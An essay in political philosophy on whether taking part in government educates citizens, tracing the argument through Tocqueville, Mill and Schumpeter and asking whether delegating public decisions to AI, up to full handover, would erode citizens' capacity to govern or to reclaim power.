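# Does taking part in government educate citizens, and would AI rule cost them that education?

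## What the educative argument claims

The educative argument in political philosophy holds that people become more capable citizens by taking part in public decisions, and that this is a reason to let them decide even where somebody else would decide better. Knobloch and Gastil (2013), in *participant accounts of political transformation*, call it the "self-transformation thesis", a term from the political theorist Mark Warren. They summarize it as the idea that democracy needs certain attitudes and habits in its citizens, and that people develop these best through experiences about as complicated as democracy itself.

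In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill imagined a good despot, an absolute ruler who governs wisely, and asked what his subjects would still lack. Artificial intelligence makes the question less fanciful. If AI systems came to make better public decisions than voters and legislatures do, would people lose anything by letting them decide?

### Three reasons for self-government

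One reason to value self-government is its results. Rulers who need votes have to pay attention to voters, and ordinary people know things about their own troubles that officials don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* also sets out a mathematical version of this argument, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, votes for what they believe is right, and votes independently of the others, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Critics reply that real voters rarely meet those conditions. Either way, the argument depends on self-government producing better results than the alternatives, so anyone who values it only for its good laws should prefer a machine that makes better ones.

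A second reason is that people owe it to each other to decide as equals. They disagree about how to run the society they share, and giving each person an equal say is a way to settle the matter without ranking anyone's view below anyone else's. Superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, just as a neighbour who knows far more about gardening than you may not replant your garden uninvited. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy", a term borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund.

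The educative argument rests on a third reason, which is the effect that governing has on the people who take part. Philosophers have claimed that it makes them more independent, active, rational and moral, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes all of these as instrumental benefits. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about, rather than in itself. A vaccination, for example, has instrumental value because it prevents disease. On the educative argument, taking part in government is valuable because it improves citizens. The qualities they gain may be good in themselves, or good because they lead to better laws, or both.

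Because the educative argument is instrumental, it depends on a claim about cause and effect. It fails if taking part in government does not improve people, or if something less demanding improves them just as much. The reason from equality can't be refuted in this way. But some philosophers, the pure instrumentalists, reject the reason from equality and judge forms of government only by their effects on laws and on people. A pure instrumentalist who became convinced that AI makes better laws than people do would have little besides the educative argument to hold against AI rule.

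### The four parts of civic capacity

Civic capacity is the judgment, sense of responsibility, public spirit and practical skills that people need to govern themselves. For example, the residents of an apartment block would use all four in dealing with a leaking roof.

A resident uses judgment when she compares two builders' quotes and notices that the cheaper one leaves out the scaffolding. Another resident, who argued for putting the repair off until spring, shows a sense of responsibility if a top-floor ceiling comes down in February and she sees it as partly her own doing and helps sort it out. The man on the ground floor, where the leak will never reach, shows public spirit when he votes to pay his share. Practical skills include booking the room, reading the accounts, and chairing the meeting so that the loudest person does not use up the evening.

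A person can easily have some of these qualities without the others. A good lobbyist has judgment and skill but may have no public spirit, and a generous neighbour may be very bad at reading a balance sheet. So a finding that people who vote know more facts about politics is evidence about only one part of judgment, and doesn't show whether voting made them more responsible or public-spirited.

### The argument in four premises

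Spelled out, the educative argument runs like this:

1. Civic capacity matters, both in itself and because good government depends on it.
2. Deciding public matters, with real effect, develops civic capacity and maintains it.
3. Nothing else does so as well at an acceptable cost.
4. The gain in civic capacity outweighs the loss from worse decisions.

If all four are true, people should go on deciding public matters even where someone else would decide them better.

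Premise 1 has two parts, and AI challenges only the first. The first is that foolish and selfish citizens produce bad laws when they choose the laws or the lawmakers. This would no longer be true under a ruler that governed well whatever its subjects were like. The second is that a capable, public-spirited life is better than a passive one, even when the passive person is equally safe and well fed. Many people believe this, but it is a judgment about what is good for human beings, and surveys of voters or jurors can't settle it.

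The second premise is a causal claim, and it depends heavily on the words "with real effect". The real-stakes condition is the claim that participation educates only if it can change what is decided. Mill argues that very few people will take the trouble to think when their thinking changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account adds a social mechanism by which participation educates. People who decide together have to listen and justify themselves to one another, so they have to think at least partly about other people's interests. A juror is one of perhaps twelve and can hang the jury, but a voter in a national election is one of millions and will almost certainly never change the result. Premise 2 could therefore be true of juries and false of elections, in which case the argument would support much less than democracy as most countries practise it.

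The claim that taking part in government develops civic habits is also separate from the claim that it maintains them. People may form these habits by the age of twenty, with later practice only keeping them from fading, or serving on a town council for the first time at fifty may change a person a lot.

A sceptic might start with premise 3, because it rules out every substitute. The obvious substitute is school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* explains that people's civic habits and values are relatively easy to change while they are young, and that many countries explicitly give schools the job of preparing citizens. It adds that civic education goes on at every age and in many places besides school. Clubs, unions and congregations might provide some of it, and so might a well-made simulation. A defender of the premise can answer that a mock parliament has no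 real stakes, or that school can develop a capacity without maintaining it for the next sixty years. Both answers rely on premise 2, so if real stakes turn out not to matter much, premise 3 is weakened too.

Premise 4 depends on how much worse the citizens' decisions are, so the argument may succeed against a slightly better ruler and fail against a vastly better one. Making a few hundred residents more capable is worth a little waste in the parks budget, but thousands of avoidable deaths from a badly run health service are harder to justify. The people harmed by bad decisions also may not be the ones who learn from making them. When an inexperienced jury convicts an innocent defendant, for example, the defendant suffers for the jurors' education.

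Defenders of the argument can accept some delegation, because the four premises don't require citizens to decide everything. If people get most of the benefit from a modest share of public business, such as schools, planning and local policing, they could keep that share and delegate the decisions where mistakes can kill people. How much practice is enough is an empirical question, and we need at least a rough answer to assess premise 4.

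### The recovery argument

People often confuse the educative argument with what can be called the recovery argument, which reaches a similar conclusion. Any ruler can fail, or fall under the control of people who use it for their own ends. Replacing a ruler takes civic capacity, because citizens have to notice the failure, agree that it is one, organise, and then govern themselves or choose someone who can. That capacity decays without use, so a people that has stopped governing may no longer know how when it needs to take government back.

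Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, makes a closely related argument. Yao accepts that citizens of a democracy delegate lawmaking to representatives, but holds that if they lost all ability to understand, criticise and replace those representatives, the democracy would be one in name only. Yao argues that people need recurring occasions to use their abilities in order to keep them, and that each successful delegation removes one. Nobody notices the loss at first, because the results keep arriving and may even improve. It becomes apparent when someone has to explain, repair or refuse the system. Yao's analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it explains how the decay could happen but doesn't establish how fast it does.

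Rost raises the problem that people governed by an AI with abilities far enough beyond their own might be unable to tell whether it was failing, however often they had sat on juries and councils. Legislatures can safely delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the power back. Citizens under such an AI would still need civic capacity to take power back, but it would not be enough.

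The educative and recovery arguments can fail separately. Suppose the everyday benefits of participation are real but too small to justify noticeably worse government. Premise 4 is then false, and the educative argument fails. The recovery argument survives. It values civic capacity as a kind of insurance, and people sensibly insure against disasters they do not expect. Someone could think a politically active life is no better than a quiet one and still want to be able to remove their rulers.

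If the ruler could never fail or be corrupted, or if it were so powerful that no amount of civic capacity could dislodge it, the recovery argument would give no reason to preserve that capacity. The educative argument would still apply, because a people with no decisions to make would lack something that, according to premise 1, is good in itself.

The two also recommend different amounts of participation. If civic capacity is good for the person who has it, everyone should have some, and a country where only one citizen in ten is politically capable has failed the other nine. If it matters for recovery, a country might need only enough practised people, spread widely enough, just as a town needs a volunteer fire brigade but doesn't need every resident to join. Yao would set the number fairly high and warns against leaving the capacity to a small group of experts.

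If civic capacity neither grew with use nor faded without it, there would be no educational case for participation and no reason to fear that citizens would fall out of practice.

### Four degrees of automated rule

How much either argument counts against AI depends on what the AI does. Automated rule is government in which AI systems make some or all public decisions, and it comes in degrees. The first row below marks the threshold of automated rule, because an AI adviser makes no public decisions.

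| Degree | Who sets the goals | Who chooses the policy | Who decides the single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Citizens and their representatives | Citizens and their representatives | Human officials |
| Administration under human rules | Citizens and their representatives | Citizens and their representatives | AI |
| Policy towards goals citizens set | Citizens and their representatives | AI | AI |
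| Full handover | AI | AI | AI |

If a city with too few public flats uses AI as an adviser, its council asks the AI for options and then argues and votes as before. The French government has already built a model of this kind to help Parliament consider amendments, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that AI should make information easier to reach but leave the deliberating alone, because people change their minds through the slow work of understanding other people's views. Even as an adviser, AI can let a council skip that work if it provides a finished recommendation instead of a clear summary of the waiting list.

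With AI as administrator, the council writes the rule for who gets a flat and the AI applies it to each applicant. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) points out that legislatures and courts have long had to control agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purposes. Administrative law, Caputo notes, contains rules on when to delegate, what to delegate, and how to control the agency. Caputo is writing about using AI to govern AI, but the same rules would suit a housing office.

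At the next degree the voters say only what they want, perhaps that no family should wait more than two years and that rents should not outpace wages. The AI picks the allocation rule, the building sites and the taxes. Yao's whole analysis assumes a system like this, which carries out any task flawlessly once people have specified the goal but has no authority over which goals should govern. In practice the AI will still end up setting some goals, because voters who ask for short waits and low rents have not said which to give up when there isn't enough money for both.

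Full handover, or simply handover, removes the boundary and gives AI final authority over public decisions, including what the city should try to achieve. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, describes belief in handover as the view that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over humanity's direction and future. The public dispute among AI companies that Mills (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, is sometimes about handover and sometimes about much more limited kinds of delegation. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates two questions that are mixed up in the dispute: whether machines should govern people, and whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now.

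The educative argument counts most heavily against handover, which leaves citizens nothing to decide. It also has some force at the third degree, where people still choose ends but get no practice at the harder work of finding means and living with the trade-offs. The recovery argument already applies at the second degree. Citizens there keep all their formal power over the rules, but within a generation there may be no housing officer left who has ever decided a case by hand, and so nobody to tell the council that its rule works badly.

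Formal authority can also be a misleading measure of how much practice people get in governing. A council that always adopts the AI's first option without discussion is formally at the first degree, but its members get about as much practice as they would at the third.

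## 1835 to 1861: Tocqueville, Mill and the good despot

The educative argument took its modern shape in two books. In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), Alexis de Tocqueville used a tour of the United States to work out how a people could be equal without losing its freedom. He feared a government that would look after people so thoroughly that they lost the ability to look after themselves. John Stuart Mill reviewed both volumes and used them as evidence in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). There he imagined the good despot and asked whether a government of the kind Tocqueville feared would be bad even if it made no mistakes.

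### Towns and juries as schools

The American majority could pass general laws, but it relied on town and county officers to carry them out and often could not control them. Tocqueville valued this because the towns and counties could weaken the effect of an oppressive law. The arrangement also gave ordinary people public business to do, much of it simple enough for anyone with good sense. Teaching American History's *What is the role of townships in a healthy democracy for Tocqueville?* places his chapters on the New England towns in a French liberal tradition, alongside Montesquieu and Benjamin Constant, that stressed taking part in local government.

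Tocqueville admitted that people might doubt the jury's usefulness as a way of doing justice, and he did not know whether it helped the parties to a lawsuit, but he was certain that it helped the jurors. He compared it to a free public school that is always open, where jurors learned their rights, picked up the law from the judge and the lawyers, and spent time with some of the best-educated people in the district. He thought that attending to affairs other than their own made jurors less selfish, and that serving taught them to take responsibility for what they did. In his view, civil juries, which settle disputes over matters such as debts, taught more than criminal ones. Few people expect to be prosecuted, but anyone may face a lawsuit, so a civil juror has good reason to judge his neighbour as he would want his neighbour to judge him.

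Civil juries don't fit the real-stakes condition well, though. By Tocqueville's account, the judge in a civil case summed up the arguments, told the jurors which question they had to settle and answered the points of law. Tocqueville called the judge's influence over the verdict almost unlimited. The jurors were in much the same position as a council that always adopts its AI adviser's first option, yet he gave civil juries most of the credit for Americans' practical good sense. Perhaps formal responsibility is enough to make people pay attention, even when they nearly always defer. Or perhaps jurors learned as apprentices do, by listening for hours to a skilled person reason aloud. In that case, much of the benefit came from the judge, and a good course of lectures might have taught them as much.

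Tocqueville had no comparison that could show whether juries make people more capable. He observed that the English had grown more attached to the jury as they became more enlightened. We would expect this if juries make people capable, but also if capable people choose to keep their juries.

### A mild and caring despotism

Near the end of the second volume, Tocqueville described what might become of a democratic people that gave up this kind of practice. He first noted that the Roman emperors could take a man's property or life but left most of daily life alone, and that many towns in the empire went on running their own affairs. The despotism he feared, by contrast, would be gentle and would reach into everything. He thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit it, but he could not find a better one, so he described it instead.

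In the despotism Tocqueville feared, citizens live apart, absorbed in their families, friends and small pleasures. The power above them is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It keeps them safe, foresees their needs, directs their industry and divides up their inheritances. It would resemble a parent if it wanted them to grow up, but it prefers to keep them children. It rarely forces anyone to do anything. Instead, it covers society with small, uniform rules that make it harder to act, and people find less and less use for a will of their own.

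Tocqueville thought such a government might well be elected. People want both to be led and to be free, and they feel they have managed both when they choose their own guardians. He compared them to toddlers in leading-strings, the straps adults once used to hold up children learning to walk. They don't mind the straps because the people as a whole hold the other end. He much preferred this to an unelected despotism, but he did not believe that voting every few years would keep anybody capable of self-government. He even suspected that freedom mattered more in small matters than in great ones, because orders about great matters are rare and affect few people, while interference in small matters affects everyone daily, until they stop trying.

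Tocqueville concluded that people who have lost the habit of governing themselves will also choose their rulers badly, so in time they will misuse the one power they have kept. This conclusion belongs to the recovery argument. If he was right, citizens can't safely keep the vote and delegate everything else, which is roughly what they would do if they set the goals and left all the policy to an AI. He expected such a country to collapse fairly soon through its rulers' vices and its people's ineptitude. It would then either build freer institutions or submit to a single master, and he gave no reason to expect one rather than the other.

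To prevent this, Tocqueville recommended giving part of the administration to bodies of private citizens serving temporarily, along with strong associations, independent courts and a free press. His whole account was a forecast. He had no example to support it and insisted that nothing of the kind had ever existed.

### Two tests of a government

Mill started from the more general question of how to tell a good government from a bad one. According to *J. S. Mill and the Epistemic Justification of Democracy* (Cerovac, 2021), the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and Mill's father, James Mill, took human nature as fixed and looked for the government that would best protect people as they were. The younger Mill instead thought that people could improve, and that their government was one of the things that made them better or worse.

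In his second chapter Mill compares institutions to machinery, which does nothing without a force to drive it. The best rules of court procedure are useless if witnesses generally lie and judges take bribes, and so is a wide suffrage if voters pick whichever candidate spends the most money on them. That force is the character of the people, so Mill judges a government both by how well it does the public's business with the abilities people already have and by whether it makes them more intelligent, more virtuous and more active.

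Mill conceded that the best ways to run courts, taxes and public offices were much the same in a monarchy as in a free country, although a monarch was less likely to adopt them. He also thought that running them well was itself an education. A people with just laws and honest, efficient courts would be well on the way to a higher stage of development, whoever had provided them. So a very competent despot would pass the test of business and partly pass the test of improvement. Mill needed a separate argument to show that the despot would fail the test of improvement overall.

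### What the good despot's subjects would be like

In the third chapter, Mill imagines a despot who provides good laws, fair courts, light taxes and able officials in every post. He concedes that this assumes a lot, because the despot would need to know in detail what every branch of the administration was doing in every district, and a king has no more hours in a day than a labourer. This practical objection is strong against a human ruler but weaker against an AI. Mill supposes the difficulty solved and asks what sort of people would grow up under such a government.

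Mill thought that a good despot's subjects would stop thinking about public affairs, because nothing would come of it. They could at most make suggestions, and only people with an established reputation could hope that anyone in charge would listen. People would still use their intelligence to manage their households and trades, a few scholars would study science for its own sake, and the bureaucracy would train its recruits. But everyone outside the bureaucracy would understand public affairs only as well as people understand a craft whose tools they have never used.

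An obvious objection is that people happily study things they cannot affect. Football supporters will argue for a week about a team selection, though they will never pick the team. Mill's comparison with tools suggests the reply that a supporter may know a lot but has never had to drop a popular player and face him the next morning. On this view, a spectator can acquire information and even some judgment, but has no experience of responsibility.

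Mill also wrote that "the food of feeling is action." He thought that even family affection depends on people doing things for one another, so someone with nothing to do for their country will not care about it. He considered whether religion might make up for this, but decided that under a despotism it would narrow to a concern with one's own salvation. People would turn to their material interests and then to their amusements, and the nation would begin to decline.

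He also argued that good despots can be worse in this respect than bad ones. A bad despot who has provided for his own pleasures may leave people alone, whereas a good one insists on doing their business for them, and better than they could. Mill's example was Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the minister who required French manufacturers to use fixed methods of production.

Mill's answer to anyone who sees nothing wrong with a passive, contented people was that passive people are seldom contented. They want what others have but do not expect to get it by their own efforts, so they resent those who have it. He thought it much easier for an energetic person to learn patience than for a passive one to learn energy, and he credited all human improvement to dissatisfied people. He remarked that when something goes wrong, the French recommend patience and the English call it a shame, and that the people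 who call it a shame do more good in the long run. These claims are not evidence. He supported the one about envy with sweeping remarks about "Orientals" and southern Europeans, in which he readily treated prejudices about nations as facts about government.

### The despot who allows free discussion

Mill imagined a despot who might avoid these effects by allowing a free press, letting towns manage their own affairs and even consulting an elected council, while keeping taxation and the final say on laws for himself. Mill admitted that this would remove a considerable part of the harm. People would become politically active and capable again, and form opinions that did not simply echo the government's.

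Sooner or later, though, a majority of them would oppose something the despot wanted to do. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king, and the people govern. If he refuses, he must either silence them, which brings back the original problem, or rule against their lasting opposition until he has to yield or be replaced by someone who will. Education would also weaken his rule, because any education that makes people more than machines will in time make them demand control over their own lives. Mill noted that the leaders of French philosophy in the eighteenth century had been pupils of the Jesuits.

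This dilemma depends on a view about power as well as one about education. Mill assumed that every government displeases many people, which is a safe assumption, and that no ruler can resist a hostile majority indefinitely. The second assumption was plausible for kings, who needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to keep obeying them. It is much less certain for a ruler, human or AI, that could govern without such people.

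The self-limiting despot also weakens the educative argument, because he leaves his subjects much of what Mill wanted them to have. Mill's remaining complaint was that they would hold their liberties only by permission, knowing their master could withdraw them at any moment. This objection is to their insecurity and status, and it would apply even if they learned as much as the citizens of a free country.

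### Augustus and Tiberius

Mill then claimed that in a country with any degree of civilisation, a good despotism does more damage than a bad one. His example was Rome, where the first emperor, Augustus, ruled mildly for about forty years and was succeeded by the far more oppressive Tiberius. Mill thought the Romans would probably have rebelled against Tiberius if nearly two generations of comfortable subjection had not already broken their spirit.

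This is an early version of the recovery argument. It holds even if Augustus governed well, because the better he governed, the less reason anyone had to practise resisting him. The damage showed only under his successor, when people needed an ability they had stopped using, so anyone who judged the arrangement by its results during Augustus's lifetime would have called it a success.

The example is weak as history. Decades of civil war before Augustus took control had killed many of the people most likely to resist an emperor and exhausted the rest, so either the wars or Augustus's rule could explain why nobody overthrew Tiberius. The example is also hard to reconcile with Tocqueville's description of an empire full of active town governments. If local practice keeps people capable of freedom, many of the emperor's subjects should have stayed capable of it. Mill could answer that he meant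 the citizens of Rome itself, who had lost a share in governing the state, but that would imply that practice in local affairs does less to help people recover from despotism than Tocqueville hoped.

Mill did allow absolute power in an extreme emergency, provided that it was temporary and the dictator used all of it to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. His examples were Solon of Athens and Pittacus of Mytilene.

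### Juries, parish offices and the vote

Mill's first example of the good effects of participation was Athens, where ordinary citizens sat in the assembly and on very large juries. He believed this had raised the average Athenian's intellect far above the level any other mass of people had yet reached. As evidence, he cited the quality of the speeches that orators thought worth addressing to ordinary citizens. This evidence is weak, because later generations had good reason to preserve the best speeches and let the rest disappear.

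Mill claimed a similar but much smaller benefit for Englishmen of the lower middle class, who had to serve on juries and in parish offices, the unpaid posts of local government. Most people's work, he wrote, is a routine done to satisfy daily wants, and nothing in it leads them to think about anyone outside their own circle. A juror or parish officer, by contrast, has to weigh interests other than his own and apply rules that exist for the common good, usually beside colleagues with more experience of doing so. He comes to feel part of the public. Without this "school of public spirit", a man sees his neighbour only as a rival, because they never do anything together.

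Mill was sure that serving on juries and in parish offices made men very different from those who had only kept accounts or worked behind a counter. He did not compare the same men before and after they served, so he could not rule out that parishes chose their more capable residents for office. Juries are better evidence because people do not volunteer for them.

Mill therefore concluded that even the smallest public function is useful, and that people should participate as much as the general improvement of their community allows. Carole Pateman later built a case for participatory democracy on this part of his argument. But Mill added that in any community larger than a small town, most people can take part only in very minor public business, so the ideal government must be representative. That leaves the typical citizen with a vote and an occasional turn on a jury. The argument therefore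 supports representative democracy only if voting teaches people something.

Mill believed that voting educates citizens, and he cited Tocqueville's whole book as evidence, although Tocqueville doubted that an occasional vote could keep a dependent people capable. Mill's argument against the good despot was that people think only when their thinking may have an effect. That argument can't explain how voting educates people, because a single voter among millions has almost no reason to think. Mill's answer was that other people need to persuade the voter. Candidates and campaigners bring him arguments, and from these a manual labourer learns that distant events affect his own life. Mill compared people without votes to the audience in a courtroom, who hear the same speeches as the jury, though nobody is addressing them and nothing depends on what they decide.

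Mill illustrated how much people without a vote miss by comparing what an average middle-class woman knew about politics with what her husband or brothers knew. The comparison is weak evidence, because the law and custom of the time kept women out of far more than voting. If having a vote does educate people, the effect also depends on how campaigns behave. A party that only reminds its supporters to vote, and never tries to change anyone's mind, gives them very little of this education.

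### More votes for the educated

Mill argued that voting educates people, but he would have denied the vote to several groups. He excluded anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and suggested that applicants copy out a sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar. He also excluded people who paid no taxes and those who had received parish relief (public assistance) in perhaps the previous five years. He did say that society had a duty to put schooling within everyone's reach, which would have helped people excluded for illiteracy. But his reason for excluding people on relief had nothing to do with learning. He argued that people who live on others' money give up their claim to an equal say in how to spend it. Yet he had just written that voting matters most for people who have little else to stimulate their thinking, and that would have included many paupers.

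Among those who qualified, Mill proposed giving two or more votes to people whose occupations suggested superior judgment, such as employers, bankers and manufacturers, and to members of the professions and university graduates. Anyone, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. He rejected extra votes for wealth itself, and he held that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everybody else. He still regarded equal voting as wrong in principle, because it led citizens to believe that ignorance deserved as much power as knowledge.

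Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, finds three arguments for this scheme in Mill. Plural votes would stop the working class from passing laws in its own interest alone, teach the public to respect intellectual competence, and give more weight to the opinions most likely to be right. Turner then asks why Mill still gave incompetent voters one vote and called it a personal injustice to withhold it. Turner's answer is that voting serves two purposes for Mill. It makes a person's interests and point of view known, which everyone is entitled to do and which takes no special competence. It also helps to steer the country towards the common good, which some people do better than others.

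The educative argument gives another reason for including everyone, but a less secure one, because it would give no reason to let a group vote if that group turned out to learn nothing from voting. It also seems to support equal votes, since a larger share of power should be a stronger stimulus to learn. Mill anticipated this objection. He replied that having some power encourages people to think, but having all of it does the opposite, because people whom nobody can resist no longer need to give reasons or listen to them. He thought that people learn most while they are rising into power, and that the best position is to have enough power to make reason prevail but not enough to override it.

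This amends the real-stakes condition, because on Mill's account participation stops being educational once a group can get whatever it wants. The same reasoning explains why a despot would learn nothing from ruling, but it is less convincing as a case against equal votes. Under equal suffrage a labourer has only one vote, so he still has to persuade other people unless labourers already agree about everything. Mill assumed that the working class would vote as a bloc. Without that assumption, equal voting leaves each voter in roughly the position Mill recommended.

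In *J.S. Mill on Plural Voting, Competence and Participation*, Miller (2003) defends Mill's consistency. According to Miller, Mill believed that participation educates people only when it is combined with competence, and plural voting was his way of keeping the two together. A town meeting where nobody understands drains will not teach anyone about them. This is a reason to include competent people in the discussion, but they could take part without extra votes.

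Many interpreters have read Mill's plural voting scheme as a temporary measure to ease the way to universal suffrage. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill meant it to last. This reading is favoured by Mill's statement that he would still support plural voting even if all his best hopes for an equal suffrage were certainties. But Turner notes that Mill conceded in his later *Autobiography* that good universal schooling might make it unnecessary.

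### Peoples Mill called unready

Mill's largest exception follows from his condition that people should participate as much as their community's improvement allows. Mill, who had spent most of his working life at the East India Company, did not think that most of the people under British rule in India had improved enough. In his first two chapters, he ranks peoples by stages of development. He thought the peoples he called savages first had to learn to obey, which required a ruler with nearly absolute power. People coming out of slavery could follow orders but not general rules, so they needed a ruler who held force in reserve and left them to do much for themselves. He called this the government of leading-strings, a term Tocqueville's English translator had used for a comfortable servitude. Mill considered it acceptable only as a method of training that taught people to walk alone.

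Mill's condition was that a government that helps a people through one stage must not make them unfit for the next. He thought the rulers of ancient Egypt and China had made their peoples unfit in this way, but his third chapter gives strong reasons to expect the same of any despotism. If people become capable by taking part in government and passive when others rule them, a despot is unlikely to prepare them for self-government. The despot also has a reason to delay, because he decides when the people are ready and would lose power by saying they are.

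Suppose that people need civic capacity to govern themselves, and that they gain it by governing themselves. One could conclude that they should start at once, on a small scale, and learn, or that people who have never governed cannot be trusted to begin. Mill supplied material for both conclusions. He wrote that people learn to do things that are new to them, and that urging the Italians to demand their freedom was part of preparing them for it. He also admitted that when a people seems unfit for liberty, earlier bad government is usually to blame, which means a ruler can cite the damage done by despotism as a reason to continue it.

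Mill himself had doubts about the colonial arrangement. In a later chapter he writes that the government of one people by another does not really exist, because a nation can keep another as a "human cattle farm" for its own profit but cannot directly attend to the other's good. At most, he says, the ruling nation can appoint some of its best men to look after the other, which is very close to rule by a good despot, except that a committee replaces the king.

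Lederman (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations*, argues that Mill applied the same thinking at home, describing much of the English working class in terms that he and others used of colonial subjects. In 1859, for instance, Mill wrote that nobody who wanted improvement could wish to give the main power in the state to people in the mental and moral condition of English workers. His plan for an expert commission to draft laws owed something to the East India Company's institutions. In Lederman's view, Mill designed his representative government for a country where the civilised and the barely civilised lived side by side, and it kept the second group's power small. Most scholars have assumed instead that Mill drew a sharp line between a civilised England fit for representative government and uncivilised colonies that were not.

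Inder Marwah, whom Lederman also discusses, reads Mill more generously. In Marwah's account, Mill judged people by whether they had learned to care about public affairs, and both the English poor and colonial subjects could learn to. Lederman replies that Mill made this capacity depend heavily on education and reason, so it still depended on how civilised he thought people were. Lederman is more convincing about Mill's language, but Mill's policies at home and abroad still differed in a way that matters to the educative argument. He wanted English workers to gain the vote, though gradually and with safeguards such as plural voting, partly because he thought they would learn from it, but he did not offer Indians the same chance to learn.

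### Participation against competence

Readers have long disagreed about whether Mill's views form a single theory. Cerovac quotes a critic who thought Mill's thinking followed two inconsistent lines, one democratic and the other elitist. Dennis Thompson's *John Stuart Mill and Representative Government* (1976) gives the best-known defence of its unity. In Thompson's reading, Mill values both participation and competence, and thinks a government should combine them at any given moment. Over time the conflict between them should shrink, because people who participate become more competent and can then safely participate more.

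On this reading, plural voting makes sense as the balance Mill thought right for England in 1861, though it would fit the story of development less well if he meant it to be permanent. The colonial exception fits only if the despotism really does prepare people to govern, and Mill never explained how anyone other than the despot could check that it was doing so.

On Thompson's reading, as Cerovac reports it, competence and participation constrain each other, and institutions should realise both at once. A government that is perfectly competent but allows no participation therefore fails, however good its decisions are. Cerovac himself interprets Mill as valuing both only for their consequences, including their effects on character, and as holding that the best government balances them in whatever way produces the best results overall. On that view, Mill rejects the good despot because he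 believes the harm to people's characters outweighs the gain from better laws. He would have to reconsider if the laws became good enough, or if the harm turned out to be small.

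## 1942 to 1999: doubts about ordinary citizens and the case for participatory democracy

Mill expected people who took part in government to become better at it. By 1942, most adults in Britain and the United States had been able to vote for more than a decade. But that year the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, that people think worse about politics than about their own affairs. Much of the later case for participation is an attempt to answer him.

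### Schumpeter's typical citizen

Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine of democracy. It holds that there is a common good, that any normal person can recognise it, and that the people elect representatives to carry out their shared will to achieve it. He denied that there was any such good, because people disagree about ultimate values. Even those who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, as when people who all want health may still disagree about vaccination.

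Schumpeter's example, unlike Mill's imaginary good despot, was a real ruler. In 1801 and 1802 Napoleon, then First Consul of France, settled the state's long quarrel with the Catholic Church through an agreement with the pope and a set of laws on worship. Schumpeter thought no democratic process could have managed it. Anticlericals could not have conceded so much, devout Catholics would have demanded more, and peasants wanted their priests back but feared that the clergy would reopen the question of who owned the land. Yet all of them could live with a settlement that somebody else imposed. Schumpeter concluded that if governments are judged by whether people end up satisfied, government by the people will often fail. He did not ask, as Mill would have, what the French had learned about compromise from having Napoleon impose a settlement.

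Schumpeter thought ordinary people were fairly sensible about their families, jobs and hobbies, because they can see the effects of what they do there and have to live with them. Salesmen, for example, find it hard to fool a housewife about food. People's judgment gets gradually worse on matters further from their daily lives. A grocer can have a defensible opinion on street cleaning, but he may accept practices in the town hall that he would never tolerate in his own shop. Voters respond promptly to tariffs and direct payments, but they look to their own short-run profit. On most national and international questions, they lose what Schumpeter called the sense of reality and treat politics as a subject for idle conversation.

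He attributed this to the citizen's lack of responsibility for the result. The voter belongs to an unworkable committee, the whole nation, and so puts less effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. In bridge he has a definite task and clear rules, and everybody knows at once whose mistake lost the trick.

Schumpeter thought more information would not help much. He argued that a lawyer who has trained for years to find the flaws in a brief will read the political news without using that training. He found political ignorance more shocking in educated people than in uneducated ones, and he expected small results from lectures, classes and discussion groups, writing that "people cannot be carried up the ladder." In his view, citizens have no firm will of their own, so politicians and interest groups can manufacture one for them, much as advertisers do. Advertisers are more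 constrained, because smokers eventually notice that a cigarette is bad, while voters may never find out whether a policy was. Schumpeter therefore wanted to limit citizens to choosing between competing leaders, who would then govern without instructions from them.

He wrote that only a laborious appraisal of conflicting evidence could settle how rational voters are, but he did not carry one out. He relied instead on Gustave Le Bon's psychology of crowds, which he admitted had a narrow factual basis, and on what economists had noticed about advertising. His other evidence was examples like the lawyer, which readers could check only against people they knew.

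### Why Mill could agree with the diagnosis

Mill could have accepted most of this, since he objected to the good despot on the grounds that people don't think hard about matters they cannot affect. Schumpeter wrote that a private citizen musing over national affairs has no scope for a responsible will and "no task at which it could develop". If people lack judgment because they lack a task, an obvious remedy is to give them one. Schumpeter instead concluded that less should be asked of citizens, though Mill would have thought they were irresponsible because they had so little to do.

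It is hard to see, though, how to give millions of people a task, since no reform can make one vote in fifty million count for much. Mill's answer was the jury and the parish office, where each person's share in the decision is large enough to notice. But this improves national politics only if people apply what they learn in small matters to large ones, and Schumpeter's example of the lawyer suggests that they may not. The lawyer has had far more practice in weighing evidence than any juror will get, yet he doesn't use that skill when he thinks about politics. So parish business would have to teach people skills and also give them a reason to use those skills on national questions, where their influence is still close to nothing.

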